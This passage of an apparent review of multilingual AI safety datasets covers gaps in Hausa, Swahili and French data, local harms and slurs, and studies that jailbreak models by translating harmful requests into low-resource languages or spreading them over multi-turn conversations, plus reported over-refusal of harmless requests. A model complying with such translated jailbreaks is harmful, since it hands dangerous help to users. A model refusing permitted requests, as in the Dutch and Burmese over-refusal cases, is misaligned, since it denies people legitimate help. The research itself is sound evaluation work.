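The six categories describe offensive or dangerous content better than they describe crime. Kenya's AI safety institute contributed 156 Swahili tasks to an international exercise that tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The audit includes these tasks but leaves them out of the coverage table because they fit none of the six categories. Readers who hear that a national institute tested AI safety in Swahili might wrongly assume that it also tested hate speech and self-harm. Conversely, datasets could cover all six categories and still barely test whether a model refuses to help with fraud.

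### Hausa rules that failed a quality check

Comparisons between languages are usually hard to interpret because different teams built the datasets in different ways. UbuntuGuard, the African test set built from experts' questions, is an exception. It used the same English source questions for Hausa and Swahili, the same models to write the rules and conversations, and the same machine translation. In each language, one native speaker checked 20 sampled pairs.

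The makers scored the translations automatically and set 70 as the lowest acceptable score. Onuoha and colleagues compare the results:

| Translated material | Hausa | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for a good reply ("policies") | 66.37 | 93.30 |
| Conversations | 93.31 | 96.99 |

The makers released the Hausa policies despite scores below their own threshold. The conversations scored well in both languages, so the translation system could evidently handle Hausa. It had trouble only with the Hausa version of the policies, whose text is more formal.

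In a test like this, a bad translation of the rules can distort the results more than a bad translation of the conversation. A guard model can't reliably judge whether the assistant broke a rule if the rule is garbled. A developer might then conclude that the guard model can't detect harm in Hausa, when the errors came from the test's translation.

Onuoha and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence that data quality is lower for languages with fewer resources. But it is a single comparison between two languages, and the automatic score may itself be less accurate for formal Hausa than for formal Swahili. A few Hausa speakers could settle whether it is by reading more of the policies. The example does show that treating languages identically can leave one worse off, since checking 20 pairs may be enough for Swahili but too few for Hausa, where there is more to correct.

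### The same tweets under several names

Swahili has more slices in the audit than French, but many of them overlap. The Swahili slice of AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset for African languages, consists of relabelled tweets from three earlier collections, PolitiKweli, AfriSenti (a sentiment-analysis dataset), and a Kenyan hate-speech corpus. Another team merged the same three sources into a political hate-speech dataset of 101,014 items.

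Four of the ten Swahili slices draw on one pool of tweets. Onuoha and colleagues calculate that counting the merged dataset as new material would roughly quadruple the apparent amount of Swahili data. A developer who trained a model on one of these datasets and tested it on another might be testing it on tweets from its training data.

AfriSenti is an odd source for this purpose because its creators deleted offensive tweets while collecting it. The remaining tweets are unlikely to include the worst abuse, regardless of any labels added later.

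Relabelling may still be useful, because several teams have now judged the same tweets under different definitions of harm. A researcher could compare their labels to see how much depends on the definition and how much on the tweet. French benchmarks also overlap, since several are translated from a shared pool of English prompts, so good results on two of them are weaker evidence than they seem.

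### Data that exists only on paper

Three of the seven Hausa slices are partly or wholly unavailable for public download. The page for NaijaOffens, a dataset of offensive language in Nigeria, lists 17,150 labelled tweets in a folder that doesn't exist. *TukaBench* describes 986 Hausa prompts, but only 300 were public when Onuoha and colleagues checked. A third dataset, HOC, is available only on request and has no stated licence, and its paper doesn't report the dataset's size.

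The audit is inconsistent about NaijaOffens. Onuoha and colleagues say they dropped it because nobody can obtain it, yet they include it in their seven Hausa slices. Leaving it out would reduce these to six, two of which a developer could not download in full. The coverage table would not change, since other datasets also contain native hate speech and harassment in Hausa.

Unreleased data is easy to overlook because the citation is real and the web page loads. Only someone who opens the files and counts the items will notice that there are fewer than reported. Onuoha and colleagues found this kind of mismatch only in Hausa. Some of it may be temporary, as the remaining *TukaBench* prompts could be uploaded at any time.

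### Why scarcity is not the whole explanation

In two of the six kinds of gap that Onuoha and colleagues examined, French does best, followed by Swahili and then Hausa. Along that order, the native data becomes narrower and data becomes harder to obtain. If a shortage of text explained everything, the languages would rank the same way on every measure.

Swahili and French have native data for the same number of categories, but only Swahili has native data on misinformation. That data exists because researchers responded to a particular election. Neither African language has native data on self-harm or sexual content, although Swahili is generally better supplied. Datasets overlap most in Swahili, where research groups repeatedly used the same few collections.

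Agreement between annotators is also lowest in Swahili. Researchers often measure it with kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In AfriHate, kappa was 0.75 for Hausa and 0.55 for Swahili. In the Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH it was only 0.13, even though local fact-checkers did the work. They had to decide whether a passage was derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous, using a scale designed for comparing countries. Onuoha and colleagues suspect that these categories didn't match distinctions the annotators would normally draw, a problem that more Swahili text would not fix.

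Only six of the 25 slices include an annotator agreement figure for their language. Measuring agreement requires several people to read the same abusive material, and some teams reasonably skip it to limit that exposure. In a language with few trained annotators, skipping it can leave the labels almost unchecked.

Onuoha and colleagues conclude that resources limit how much a research community can build, while its priorities determine what it builds. This is plausible, but three languages are too few to establish it. With only one language at each resource level, we can't tell whether a pattern in Hausa is typical of low-resource languages or peculiar to Hausa. The researchers found datasets by following citations and running targeted searches, and they expect that they missed some in Hausa and Swahili. The lack of native French data on misinformation is probably the least secure result,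 because such datasets may exist in journalism or fact-checking research that isn't classified as AI safety.

If they are right, general efforts to put more Hausa text online would not produce examples about self-harm, and somebody would have to write them deliberately. Onuoha and colleagues recommend paying native speakers to write whole conversations as well as single prompts.

### How little of the data shows a refusal

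Labelled posts can be used to train a classifier to recognise abuse, and prompts can be used to test whether a model refuses, but neither shows a model what to say. Going by the formats that Onuoha and colleagues list, ten of the 25 slices consist of labelled posts or comments, and nine consist of prompts without replies. Two more are the re-test of existing prompts and the Kenyan agent tasks.

That leaves four slices with an assistant's replies: UbuntuGuard in Hausa and Swahili, and CultureGuard and PolyGuardMix in French. All four were built to test or train guard models. A developer could extract the safe replies and train a chatbot on them, but no dataset in the audit's sample was built to provide refusal data in any of the three languages. Röttger and colleagues found a similar imbalance across languages, classing 112 of their 144 datasets as intended for evaluation and only six as examples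 of good conversations made for training.

French has more refusal data than the audit shows. RefusEU and Multi-SFT both contain French refusals, but the audit covers neither dataset. Neither includes Hausa or Swahili, so counting refusals instead of harm categories would put French ahead of Swahili rather than level with it.

Apart from the re-test and the agent tasks, the only multi-turn conversations the audit found in Hausa and Swahili are UbuntuGuard's synthetic ones. Onuoha and colleagues connect this to a 2026 study in which recent commercial models mostly refused single harmful requests in African languages but complied at rates of about 42% to 71% over longer conversations. They suggest that models are weakest where data is scarcest, though they say they can't show that one causes the other.

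A stronger objection comes from the paper's own finding that long conversations were about as effective in English. English has far more safety data, so a lack of African-language dialogues can't be the main reason for these failures. Better Hausa dialogues might still be worth having, but the failures are weak evidence for them.

These counts cover only public datasets. Companies may have Hausa or Swahili refusals they have never released, which outside auditors can't count. If the Frontier Model Forum is right that safety training rarely happens outside English, these companies probably don't have many.

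## Local harms and slurs that English categories miss

When a safety team applies an English list of harms to another language, the list may lack a category, the examples may lack local terms, the team may misjudge a word's severity or target, or a filter may flag a harmless word as a slur. Each problem needs a different fix, and more data in the language does not help with harms missing from the categories or the examples.

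### Four kinds of gap

A category may be missing. Tattle, a civic technology organisation in India, keeps a list of slurs and labels each one by what it attacks, such as gender, religion or caste. In *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, a study of how Tattle works, Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) describe how contributors pointed out that certain slurs against women also demean sex work, which none of the labels covered, and suggested a new label, "profession". A team that checks its data one label at a time is unlikely to notice that such insults are absent until somebody adds the label.

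Sometimes the category exists but its examples lack the local terms. Most lists of harms include illegal drugs, but in Bangladesh methamphetamine is sold as *yaba*, pills that also contain caffeine. A dataset that mentions only "meth" has no examples linking the word *yaba* to drugs.

Communities can also differ over how severe a word is or whom it targets, and either can change over time. Ukrainians have long called Russians *moskal* ("Muscovite"), and Russians have called Ukrainians *khokhol* ("topknot"). In *Hard Questions*, a post about Facebook's rules on hate speech, Allan (2017) recounts that after conflict began in 2014, people in both countries started reporting the word the other side used for them. Facebook reviewed the words, agreed that they had become hate speech and began removing them. A model trained on examples from 2012 would have learned a level of severity that was out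 of date by 2015.

Outsiders can also misread a word's target. Facebook removed a Burmese post about the 2021 military coup because moderators read a profanity as an insult to Chinese people. According to Digital Watch's *Facebook Oversight Board orders the platform to restore post*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's decisions, found that the moderators had mistranslated a word and that the post was better understood as criticism of the Chinese government. Meta's *Post discussing the situation in Myanmar while using profanity* (2023) describes the post as suggesting ways to cut off the military's funding, so the mistake suppressed political speech.

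The remaining gap is the opposite one, where a filter that reacts to spelling may block ordinary text because a harmless word looks like a slur. The clearest example also comes from Myanmar.

### A Burmese slur inside the word for "chair"

The Burmese word *kalar* refers to people of Indian origin, and Buddhist nationalists use it as a slur against Muslims. In late May 2017, according to Rappler, dozens of people in Myanmar reported that Facebook had temporarily barred them after they posted the word.

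Many of the people Facebook penalised over the slur *kalar* had not insulted anyone. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) lists everyday words that contain the same characters, including *kalar htaing* (chair), *kalar pae* (split pea), *kalar oat* (camel) and a word for curtain. Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry* mentions a man who lost access after joking about eating bean soup in a chair. A post with a pun about back pain disappeared because the Burmese for "cure" followed by a question particle looks almost the same as the slur. Facebook also removed posts that criticised extreme nationalism, and one that only told friends about the ban.

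Allan, then a Facebook vice president, wrote that the policy was to remove *kalar* only when someone used it to attack a person or group. He wrote that Facebook had struggled to apply the policy because context was hard to understand, but had since managed to get it right. *Who Owns a Word?*, a later account from the digital rights group EFF, reports that posts containing the word were still often removed regardless of context.

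One user quoted by Global Voices suggested that the filter check the neighbouring words. That would stop it from blocking posts about chairs and split peas, because the terms for both are fixed phrases. It would do little for posts that condemn the slur, because those could contain almost any words.

The shortcut Facebook used to moderate posts could also damage a chatbot's training data. A team that cleans Burmese text with a list of banned words would delete pages about furniture and cooking along with the abuse. If it also paired every prompt containing the string with a refusal, a model might learn to decline to give a soup recipe. This is an inference from the moderation case, since none of these reports concerns a language model.

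Tests of classifiers make the inference more plausible. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that such errors come from judging a message by its vocabulary instead of by what it does. They cite HateCheck, a set of test sentences from 2021. Four classifiers correctly passed only about 18% to 40% of its harmless sentences in which people reclaim a slur, but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. The researchers think this is probably because the classifiers had seen plenty of harmless swearing in training but few reclaimed slurs.

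Sabadin and colleagues also tested a translated word list directly. HurtLex contains offensive words in over fifty languages, and its makers produced it semi-automatically by translating an Italian source. The researchers flagged any sentence that contained a listed word:

| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Mandarin | 41.5% | 54.3% |
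| Arabic | 4.3% | 100% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% | 100% |

The hateful sentences contained no slurs or swearing, so any word list would have struggled with them. The list also flags a great deal of harmless speech in languages it covers well, and almost nothing in languages it covers thinly. The Hindi entries are in the usual Hindi script, so they matched none of the sentences in Latin letters. Lengthening the list does not solve the problem either. When the researchers restored very common words they had removed from the English list, it missed fewer of the hateful sentences (45.7%) but flagged 70.2% of the harmless ones.

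Harmless examples that contain the suspicious word are probably a better remedy. AfriGuard includes harmful and harmless requests about the same situation. A Burmese dataset could do this for single words, for example by pairing an insult with a question about split peas that uses the same word.

### Searching English safety data for Bangladeshi harms

To find out how often local terms are missing, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026), in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, started from harms in Bangladesh and looked for them in English data. Their test set, BanglaSafe, has 17 categories. They drew these from Bangladeshi law, news coverage and the case files of organisations such as the Acid Survivors Foundation, and tied each one to at least one statute or institutional source:

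| Category | Main source |
|---|---|
| *Yaba* and other narcotics | Narcotics Control Act 2018 |
| *Hundi* (informal cross-border money transfer) | Foreign exchange law of 1947; money laundering law of 2012 |
| Mobile payment fraud | Penal Code; Digital Security Act 2018 |
| Certificate forgery | Penal Code |
| Fake doctors | Medical and dental council law of 2010 |
| Food adulteration, for example with formalin | Pure Food Ordinance 1959; Safe Food Act 2013 |
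| Dowry violence | Law on violence against women and children, 2000 |
| Rape | Law on violence against women and children, 2000 |
| "Eve teasing" (public sexual harassment) | Law on violence against women and children, 2000; Penal Code |
| Acid attacks and other burns | Acid Crime Control Act 2002; Penal Code |
| Child marriage | Child Marriage Restraint Act 2017 |
| Human trafficking | Trafficking law of 2012 |
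| Communal violence | Penal Code; Digital Security Act 2018 |
| Mob lynching | Penal Code; Special Powers Act 1974 |
| Campus violence | Penal Code; university regulations |
| Banned militant organisations | Anti-Terrorism Act 2009 |
| Self-harm | Mental Health Act 2018 |

Most of these harms would fit under a broad English heading such as fraud, drugs or violence. Child marriage and food adulteration fit less obviously, and a generator that works from a short list of English categories might never produce examples of them.

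The team then searched 12 open English safety datasets, containing 80,587 distinct prompts, for 20 Bangladeshi harm terms. Of the 240 dataset-term pairs, 239 had no matches. The only match was for "dowry", an ordinary English word, and it was unrelated to Bangladesh. The datasets mentioned "methamphetamine" 290 times but never *yaba*, and "money laundering" 177 times but never *bKash*. Pairing *bKash* with money laundering is odd because it is a mobile payment service that fraudsters exploit, and *hundi* would be the closer counterpart.

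The result of 239 out of 240 is less surprising than it sounds. English datasets would be expected to lack Bengali terms, and a search for Korean or Swahili terms might find just as few. The 240 combinations also aren't independent, since English-speaking writers who have never heard of *yaba* will leave it out of every dataset they make. The count of country names is better evidence of neglect. The prompts mention India 85 times and Bangladesh twice, although India has only about eight times as many people.

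Islam and colleagues describe the 12 datasets as the kind of data that drives safety training, but most of them, including HarmBench and XSTest, are sets of test prompts. This weakens the result only a little, because two collections made for training, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, supply 52,352 of the prompts, or about 65%.

A word search can't show whether the missing words matter. According to the team, the data lacks specific vocabulary but represents the broad kinds of harm well, such as drug trafficking and financial fraud. A model may have learned from its pretraining text that *yaba* is a drug, and it could then apply what it learned from refusals about methamphetamine.

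In the team's tests of 18 models, unsafe answers were 17 percentage points more common in one style of Bengali than in another. Both styles used the same local terms, so the missing words cannot account for that difference. Islam and colleagues still attribute it partly to the missing terms in their conclusion, but they acknowledge among the paper's limitations that the search does not establish a cause. Their evidence supports the more cautious statement. The search does show that these datasets give a model no direct practice in refusing requests that use the Bangladeshi terms.

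### How speakers document harms themselves

Only people who already know the missing words can search for them. Three projects have asked native speakers to supply or choose the harms, but gave them very different amounts of control.

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) built the Aya red-teaming dataset, described in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, by paying native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write harmful prompts around a list of categories. They collected about 900 prompts per language, 7,419 in all. The writers translated each prompt into English, marked the categories of harm it involved and labelled it as global or local. One local prompt, in Filipino, is a question about why the Badjao should not be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out, and a reader who doesn't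 know this will miss much of the harm.

The writers labelled 34% of the prompts as local, but the share varied widely:

| Language | Prompts | Labelled local |
|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 1,009 | 49% |
| French | 813 | 45% |
| English | 987 | 42% |
| Spanish | 782 | 35% |
| Hindi | 915 | 34% |
| Russian | 1,007 | 26% |
| Serbian | 1,006 | about 25% |
| Arabic | 900 | 19% |

These figures do not show that Arabic speakers face fewer local harms than Filipino speakers, because the writers chose their own subjects and the label depends on what each writer thinks outsiders know. English-speaking countries have local harms too, as the high share for English illustrates, and an English dataset can easily make them look universal.

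The label also doesn't record which place a harm is local to. A Spanish prompt might concern Madrid or Mexico City, and a developer would have to read it to find out. The dataset still lets researchers compare the two kinds of harm within one language, and Aakanksha and colleagues used it to train models on each kind separately.

Tattle records much more about each item. Its list had over 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English when Chandhiramowuli and colleagues studied it in 2024. An entry can give the slur's severity, whether people use it casually and what makes it offensive, along with labels for gender, sexual content, religion, sexual identity, ethnicity, politics, caste, class, body shaming and disability. Casual use matters for over-refusal because a word that friends use as a joke needs different treatment from one that appears only in threats.

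The contributors encounter abuse in their work, which includes journalism, counselling and activism. In April 2024, eight to ten people from four feminist media organisations met online for an hour a week, discussed slurs in small groups and filled in a shared spreadsheet. They could change the labels as well as apply them, which is how "profession" came up.

That freedom is expensive. Tattle paid 23 contributors to a related project, a set of 2,000 Hindi test prompts, about $13.50 an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate for such work in India. MLCommons, the industry consortium that funded the project, accepted it only as a pilot, and Tattle concluded that it was unlikely to get funding for larger datasets made this way. The slur list also needs continual updating as people invent new insults and codes.

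*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests for ten countries in which speakers choose from suggestions that a language model makes. It divides harms into five broad categories: crime, self-harm and dangerous advice, hate, socioeconomic conflict, and politics and misinformation. Each category has five subcategories shared by all the countries and five specific to each country, for a total of 25 shared and 25 local per country.

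An OpenAI model searched the web for the local ones and proposed ten candidates for each category. A Google model then checked the candidates against five criteria, and the two models repeated these steps up to three times until seven candidates had passed. Two native speakers, who had each spent at least 15 years in the country, rated the candidates separately, and the five with the best average rank were included.

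The South Korean list includes fraud involving *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit for their housing. India's list covers deaths linked to dowry harassment, Indonesia's covers fraud against Muslim pilgrims, and the American list covers "check-washing", the alteration of stolen cheques.

This procedure is much easier to repeat in a new country than Tattle's workshops, but the speakers can only choose from what the model found. They may never see a harm that victims rarely discuss online, or discuss only in a smaller language. The tests for India are only in Hindi, so a slur that exists only in Tamil has little chance of appearing.

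### One shared list or many local ones

Local lists of harms make it harder to compare languages. If a model does worse on Korean housing fraud than on French pension fraud, the cause could be the language, the subject or the wording of the prompts. Aakanksha and colleagues faced this problem even with a common list of categories. Their writers might differ in how harmful they made their prompts, so the team also translated the English prompts into the other languages as a control.

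A shared list also makes sense for the gravest harms. Material that sexually exploits children and help with mass-casualty weapons are dangerous in any language, and MLCommons includes both among its 12 hazards. A developer with money for only a few hundred Amharic examples could reasonably start with these. A shared list also makes it harder for a single government to add criticism of itself as a category.

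But a shared list reflects the assumptions of the people who wrote it. One MLCommons hazard is "sex-related crimes", which Tattle's contributors wanted to refocus on sexual violence. Indian law has long exempted husbands from most charges of raping their wives, so a category defined by crime could leave out violence that the law permits.

English labels can also make different harms look alike. Choi and colleagues list "migrant worker abuse" for both South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Korean problem involves a government permit scheme for workers on farms and in small factories, while the Emirati one involves the *kafala* system, which ties foreign workers, many of them domestic staff, to a sponsor. A developer who generated examples from the shared label might describe neither system accurately.

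Sabadin and colleagues propose defining harms by what a message does, such as demanding payment, isolating someone from friends or asking a child to keep a secret. These acts are recognisable in any language, so on this view all languages can share the same categories and differ only in vocabulary. That would suit *yaba* and *jeonse* fraud well, but it works less well for slurs, whose effect depends on the history of a particular word. The proposal is also untested for grooming, coercion and scams because the researchers found no public datasets that would allow a test. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds such systems.

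XL-SafetyBench's mix of shared and local subcategories is the most practical approach so far, provided that developers report results for the two separately. They can then compare countries on the shared subcategories and use the local ones to find problems that no common list contains. The comparison is still imperfect because the shared prompts also use local details. A "phishing" prompt, for example, describes a scam involving a particular country's banks or messaging apps, and some of these scams may be harder for a model to recognise. The number of local subcategories is also a compromise, since each country gets five per category however many distinctive problems it has.

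### When a norm or law is itself disputed

Anyone collecting local norms must decide whose norms to collect. Two Bengali speakers who checked a sample of 143 BanglaSafe prompts agreed 95.1% of the time on whether a prompt was harmful, but the team had already excluded the most disputed subjects. Islam and colleagues accept a harm only if Bangladeshi law explicitly forbids it, or if reasonable Bangladeshis of every political and religious outlook agree that it is harmful. They say this excludes debates about blasphemy, criticism involving the political opposition, sex work, LGBTQ topics, and controversial but legal religious practices.

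The rule as written would not exclude all of these. Meeting either condition is enough, so something illegal but disputed should qualify, and Bangladesh's penal code criminalises gay sex. The team must also have used its own judgement. The result is defensible, because a model that refused everything illegal in Bangladesh would refuse to help gay people there. But excluding the whole subject may also exclude threats and blackmail against them.

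Two of the BanglaSafe categories cite the Digital Security Act, which Bangladesh replaced in 2023 after the authorities had used it against journalists and other critics. Mobile payment fraud is harmful whether or not that act is in force. A statute is useful evidence that a society recognises a harm, but because laws change and can be misused, it is a poor reason on its own to train a model to refuse.

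Some of Choi and colleagues' subcategories cover more disputed subjects, such as "succession speculation" for the United Arab Emirates, the Yellow Vest protests for France and "cancel-culture discourse" for the United States. The prompts are meant to express harmful intent, and the team balanced the political topics across ideologies. But the labels alone are too broad. "Succession speculation" could cover both a request to fabricate rumours and an ordinary question about who might rule next. A developer who used only the labels to generate refusals could produce a model that won't discuss Emirati politics.

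XL-SafetyBench also has a "Legal Landmines" category, which covers local rules on matters such as blasphemy, insults to a monarch, photography and online speech. The user is about to break one of these rules without realising it, and the model gets credit for pointing this out. A warning helps a traveller who is planning a post that could lead to arrest more than a refusal does, and the model can give one without endorsing or enforcing the law. Refusal data usually has no category for such a reply, because it sorts requests into those to answer and those to decline.

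A warning also works better when the user's location is unknown. Allan points out that posting incitement to hatred can bring a police raid in Germany, while the American constitution protects even the vilest speech. A model may receive a question in German from either country.

Somebody still has to make the decisions. Facebook ruled on *moskal* and *khokhol* by itself, and Allan admits that the ruling was at first unpopular on both sides. Tattle asks people with direct experience of abuse to describe the harm, but most contributors Chandhiramowuli and colleagues interviewed saw dealings with technology companies as outside their expertise and left those choices to Tattle. One contributor pressed for more independence and control over how the dataset is governed. The others had more urgent concerns, which for some of the journalists included physical violence.

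## Tests that translate the same harmful request

Researchers can test whether a model refuses less often in one language than in another by giving it the same harmful requests in both. They translate a set of English requests, send each version to the model in a new conversation, and label the replies. Using the same requests ensures that a difference in refusals isn't caused by, say, the Swahili requests covering more dangerous subjects than the English ones. The test reveals little about local harms, because the requests were first written in English.

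Some studies report the rate of refusals, and others report the rate of harmful answers. Some replies are neither, so readers can't calculate one rate from the other. This is one reason the studies' figures look so far apart.

### Two tests of GPT-4 in 2023

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces MultiJail, a dataset built from 300 English requests from a collection by Anthropic and 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Native speakers translated all 315 into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample. The researchers gave the requests to GPT-4 and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they call ChatGPT, then translated the replies into English and had GPT-4 label them safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or unnatural).

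| Languages | ChatGPT, unsafe | GPT-4, unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.9% | 10.2% |

The low-resource figure for ChatGPT depends heavily on Bengali, where 28.3% of its answers were unsafe. Its rates in Swahili (7.9%) and Javanese (8.6%) were both below its rate in Thai (18.1%), a medium-resource language. Without Bengali, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate would have been lower in low-resource languages than in medium-resource ones. But without Bengali, GPT-4's low-resource average would still be 8.9%, about twice its medium-resource average.

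*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, also from 2023, reports a far more alarming figure of 79% for low-resource languages, even though it tested the same version of GPT-4. The researchers used Google Translate to put 520 requests from AdvBench into 12 languages, translated the replies back into English, and labelled them by hand. These are the results for English and the four languages they class as low-resource:

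| Language | Harmful help | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |

The 79% figure counts a request as successful if GPT-4 gave harmful help in at least one of the four languages. No single language comes close to that rate, and the average across the four is 35%. The combined figure matters for someone who can choose the language, but the 16% rate for Guarani is more relevant to a Guarani speaker who uses GPT-4 in that language.

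The table also shows that GPT-4 refused least often in Hmong but gave harmful help most often in Zulu. It gave less harmful help in Hmong because it less often gave a usable answer of any kind. Many of the unclear Hmong and Guarani replies only identified the language or translated the request into English. In other unclear replies, GPT-4 misread a word, for example by taking a computer "script" for a play. Excluding unclear replies, 86% of Hmong replies were harmful, compared with 76% in Zulu and 47% in Guarani.

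The two studies mostly agree on the languages they share. GPT-4's rate of harmful answers in Bengali was 12.7% on MultiJail and 13.3% on AdvBench. In Arabic it was 3.5% and 3.7%, and in Chinese 3.5% and 2.7%. Thai differed most, at 5.1% and 10.4%. Most of the gap between the headline figures of 10% and 79% therefore comes from which low-resource languages each study chose and how it combined their results. Under the same any-language rule, GPT-4's rate for MultiJail's three low-resource languages was 22.9%.

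### Single requests to later commercial models

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (May 2026), Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They sent MultiJail requests in English and in Google translations into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, labelled the replies by hand, and found low rates of harmful answers. Only DeepSeek exceeded 10% in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English.

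Marx and Dunaiski contrast these results with ChatGPT's rate of about 83% in Swahili in 2023, and conclude that translation alone has become less effective because safeguards have improved. But the 83% comes from a separate part of the MultiJail study, in which every request included an instruction designed to defeat the model's safeguards. With that instruction, ChatGPT's rate was 72% even in English. Marx and Dunaiski sent plain translated requests, for which ChatGPT's Swahili rate in the MultiJail study was 7.9%. DeepSeek's 13.0% is higher, so the comparison provides no evidence of a large improvement. Safeguards may well have improved since 2023, but testing that would require the same requests under the same conditions.

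The sample is also very small, with only 47 of more than 300 MultiJail requests. Marx and Dunaiski translated each request back into English, scored its similarity to the original on three measures, and kept only requests that scored more than one standard deviation above their language's average on all three. DeepSeek's 17.4% and 13.0% correspond to about eight and six harmful answers. By a standard calculation, the true rate behind the 13.0% could be anywhere from about 6% to 26%.

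The filter sensibly keeps garbled requests from counting against a model, but it may also have made the test easier. The requests that machine translation handles best are probably short and plain, and those may be the easiest for a model to recognise as harmful.

Across all seven models, the language of a request had no statistically significant effect on whether the answer was harmful (p = 0.089), but the test used so few requests that it could have missed a sizeable difference. The language did affect how often the models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies. The same models gave harmful answers far more often in conversations of several turns, both in English and in the African languages.

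These models are at least a generation behind the ones now on sale. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests, but a Swahili speaker can learn very little from such a general statement. A developer would have to publish the rate for each language it tested.

### Refusals in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues tested three small open models in ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the medium-resource languages and 43.9% in the low-resource languages. Most of the drop is between the medium and low tiers, so a test that went no lower than medium-resource languages such as Hindi or Thai would have missed it.

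The three models differ a great deal:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Harmful requests refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |

Unlike the 2023 studies, this one also included 500 harmless requests in each language. In the low-resource languages, the models refused 9.8% of them on average, less than a quarter of the rate for harmful ones, so they must have detected something about the content. There were exceptions, such as Qwen, which refused harmless and harmful requests in Yoruba at nearly the same rate, but the result was clear enough for Aziz and colleagues to go on to examine the models' internal states.

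Some of the remaining 56.1% of replies were probably confused rather than harmful, as with GPT-4 in Hmong. The models are small and date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how a large commercial model would behave. They are more relevant to developers who build on small open models, which are cheap to run and adapt to a new language.

### Models that do worse in English

MSafeTemp, the template-based collection, offers a comparison on mostly newer models. Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight open models on 200 requests from HarmBench in 60 languages and measured how often each model gave an unsafe answer. The original requests have one wording each, but the translated figures average over as many as 15 rewordings per request. The team therefore also put the English requests through the same rewording process, which gives a fairer baseline:

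| Model | Original English | Reworded English | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% |

Olmo is among the safest of these models in English but the least safe in translation. Qwen3.5 stays near zero throughout. Size doesn't explain the differences, since the larger of the two original Apertus models, from Swiss universities, has the wider gap.

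Llama is less safe in English than in translation on average, but the original wordings exaggerate the difference. Its rate of unsafe answers in English falls from 13.0% to 8.0% when the English requests go through the same process as the others. The average also hides large differences between languages. Llama gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of requests in Dutch, 14.5% in Japanese and 16.0% in Yoruba. Its rate was above 8.0% in about a quarter of the languages other than English, so the finding that Llama is "worst in English" does not hold for every language.

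Neuwinger and colleagues also measured over-refusal in each language, and reading the two rates together suggests what is going on. The contrast is sharpest in languages near the extremes:

| Model and language | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo, English | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Olmo, French | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Olmo, Greek | 24.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama, English | 8.0% | 0.7% |
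| Llama, Dutch | 0.4% | 27.8% |
| Llama, Yoruba | 16.0% | 0.3% |

In these cases, the models appear to refuse requests of all kinds more readily in some languages than in others. Olmo is cautious in English and permissive in Greek, while Llama is permissive in English and so cautious in Dutch that it refuses more than a quarter of harmless requests. Olmo would need training data with more refusals in Greek, and Llama would need more helpful answers to harmless questions in Dutch. The over-refusal figures are rougher than the others because human raters disputed many of the harmless labels and because the harmless requests that passed the team's checks differ between languages.

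Olmo's rate of harmful answers is three times as high in Greek as in Amharic (7.8%), although Greek has far more text online. This also fits poorly with the idea that safety simply declines as web text becomes scarcer. Olmo may write Amharic too badly to give much harmful help, in which case the rate would rise as its Amharic improved.

### How the choice of requests changes the result

On HarmBench, Gemma-4's rate of unsafe answers falls from 6.5% in the original English to 4.2% in translation. But on 500 requests from WildGuardMix, which Neuwinger and colleagues tested in 44 languages, it rises from 0.8% to 3.2%. HarmBench requests are single, direct sentences, while those from WildGuardMix are longer and surround the harmful request with other material. Gemma may recognise direct requests easily in any language but have more trouble with the longer ones outside English, though the study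 doesn't test this explanation.

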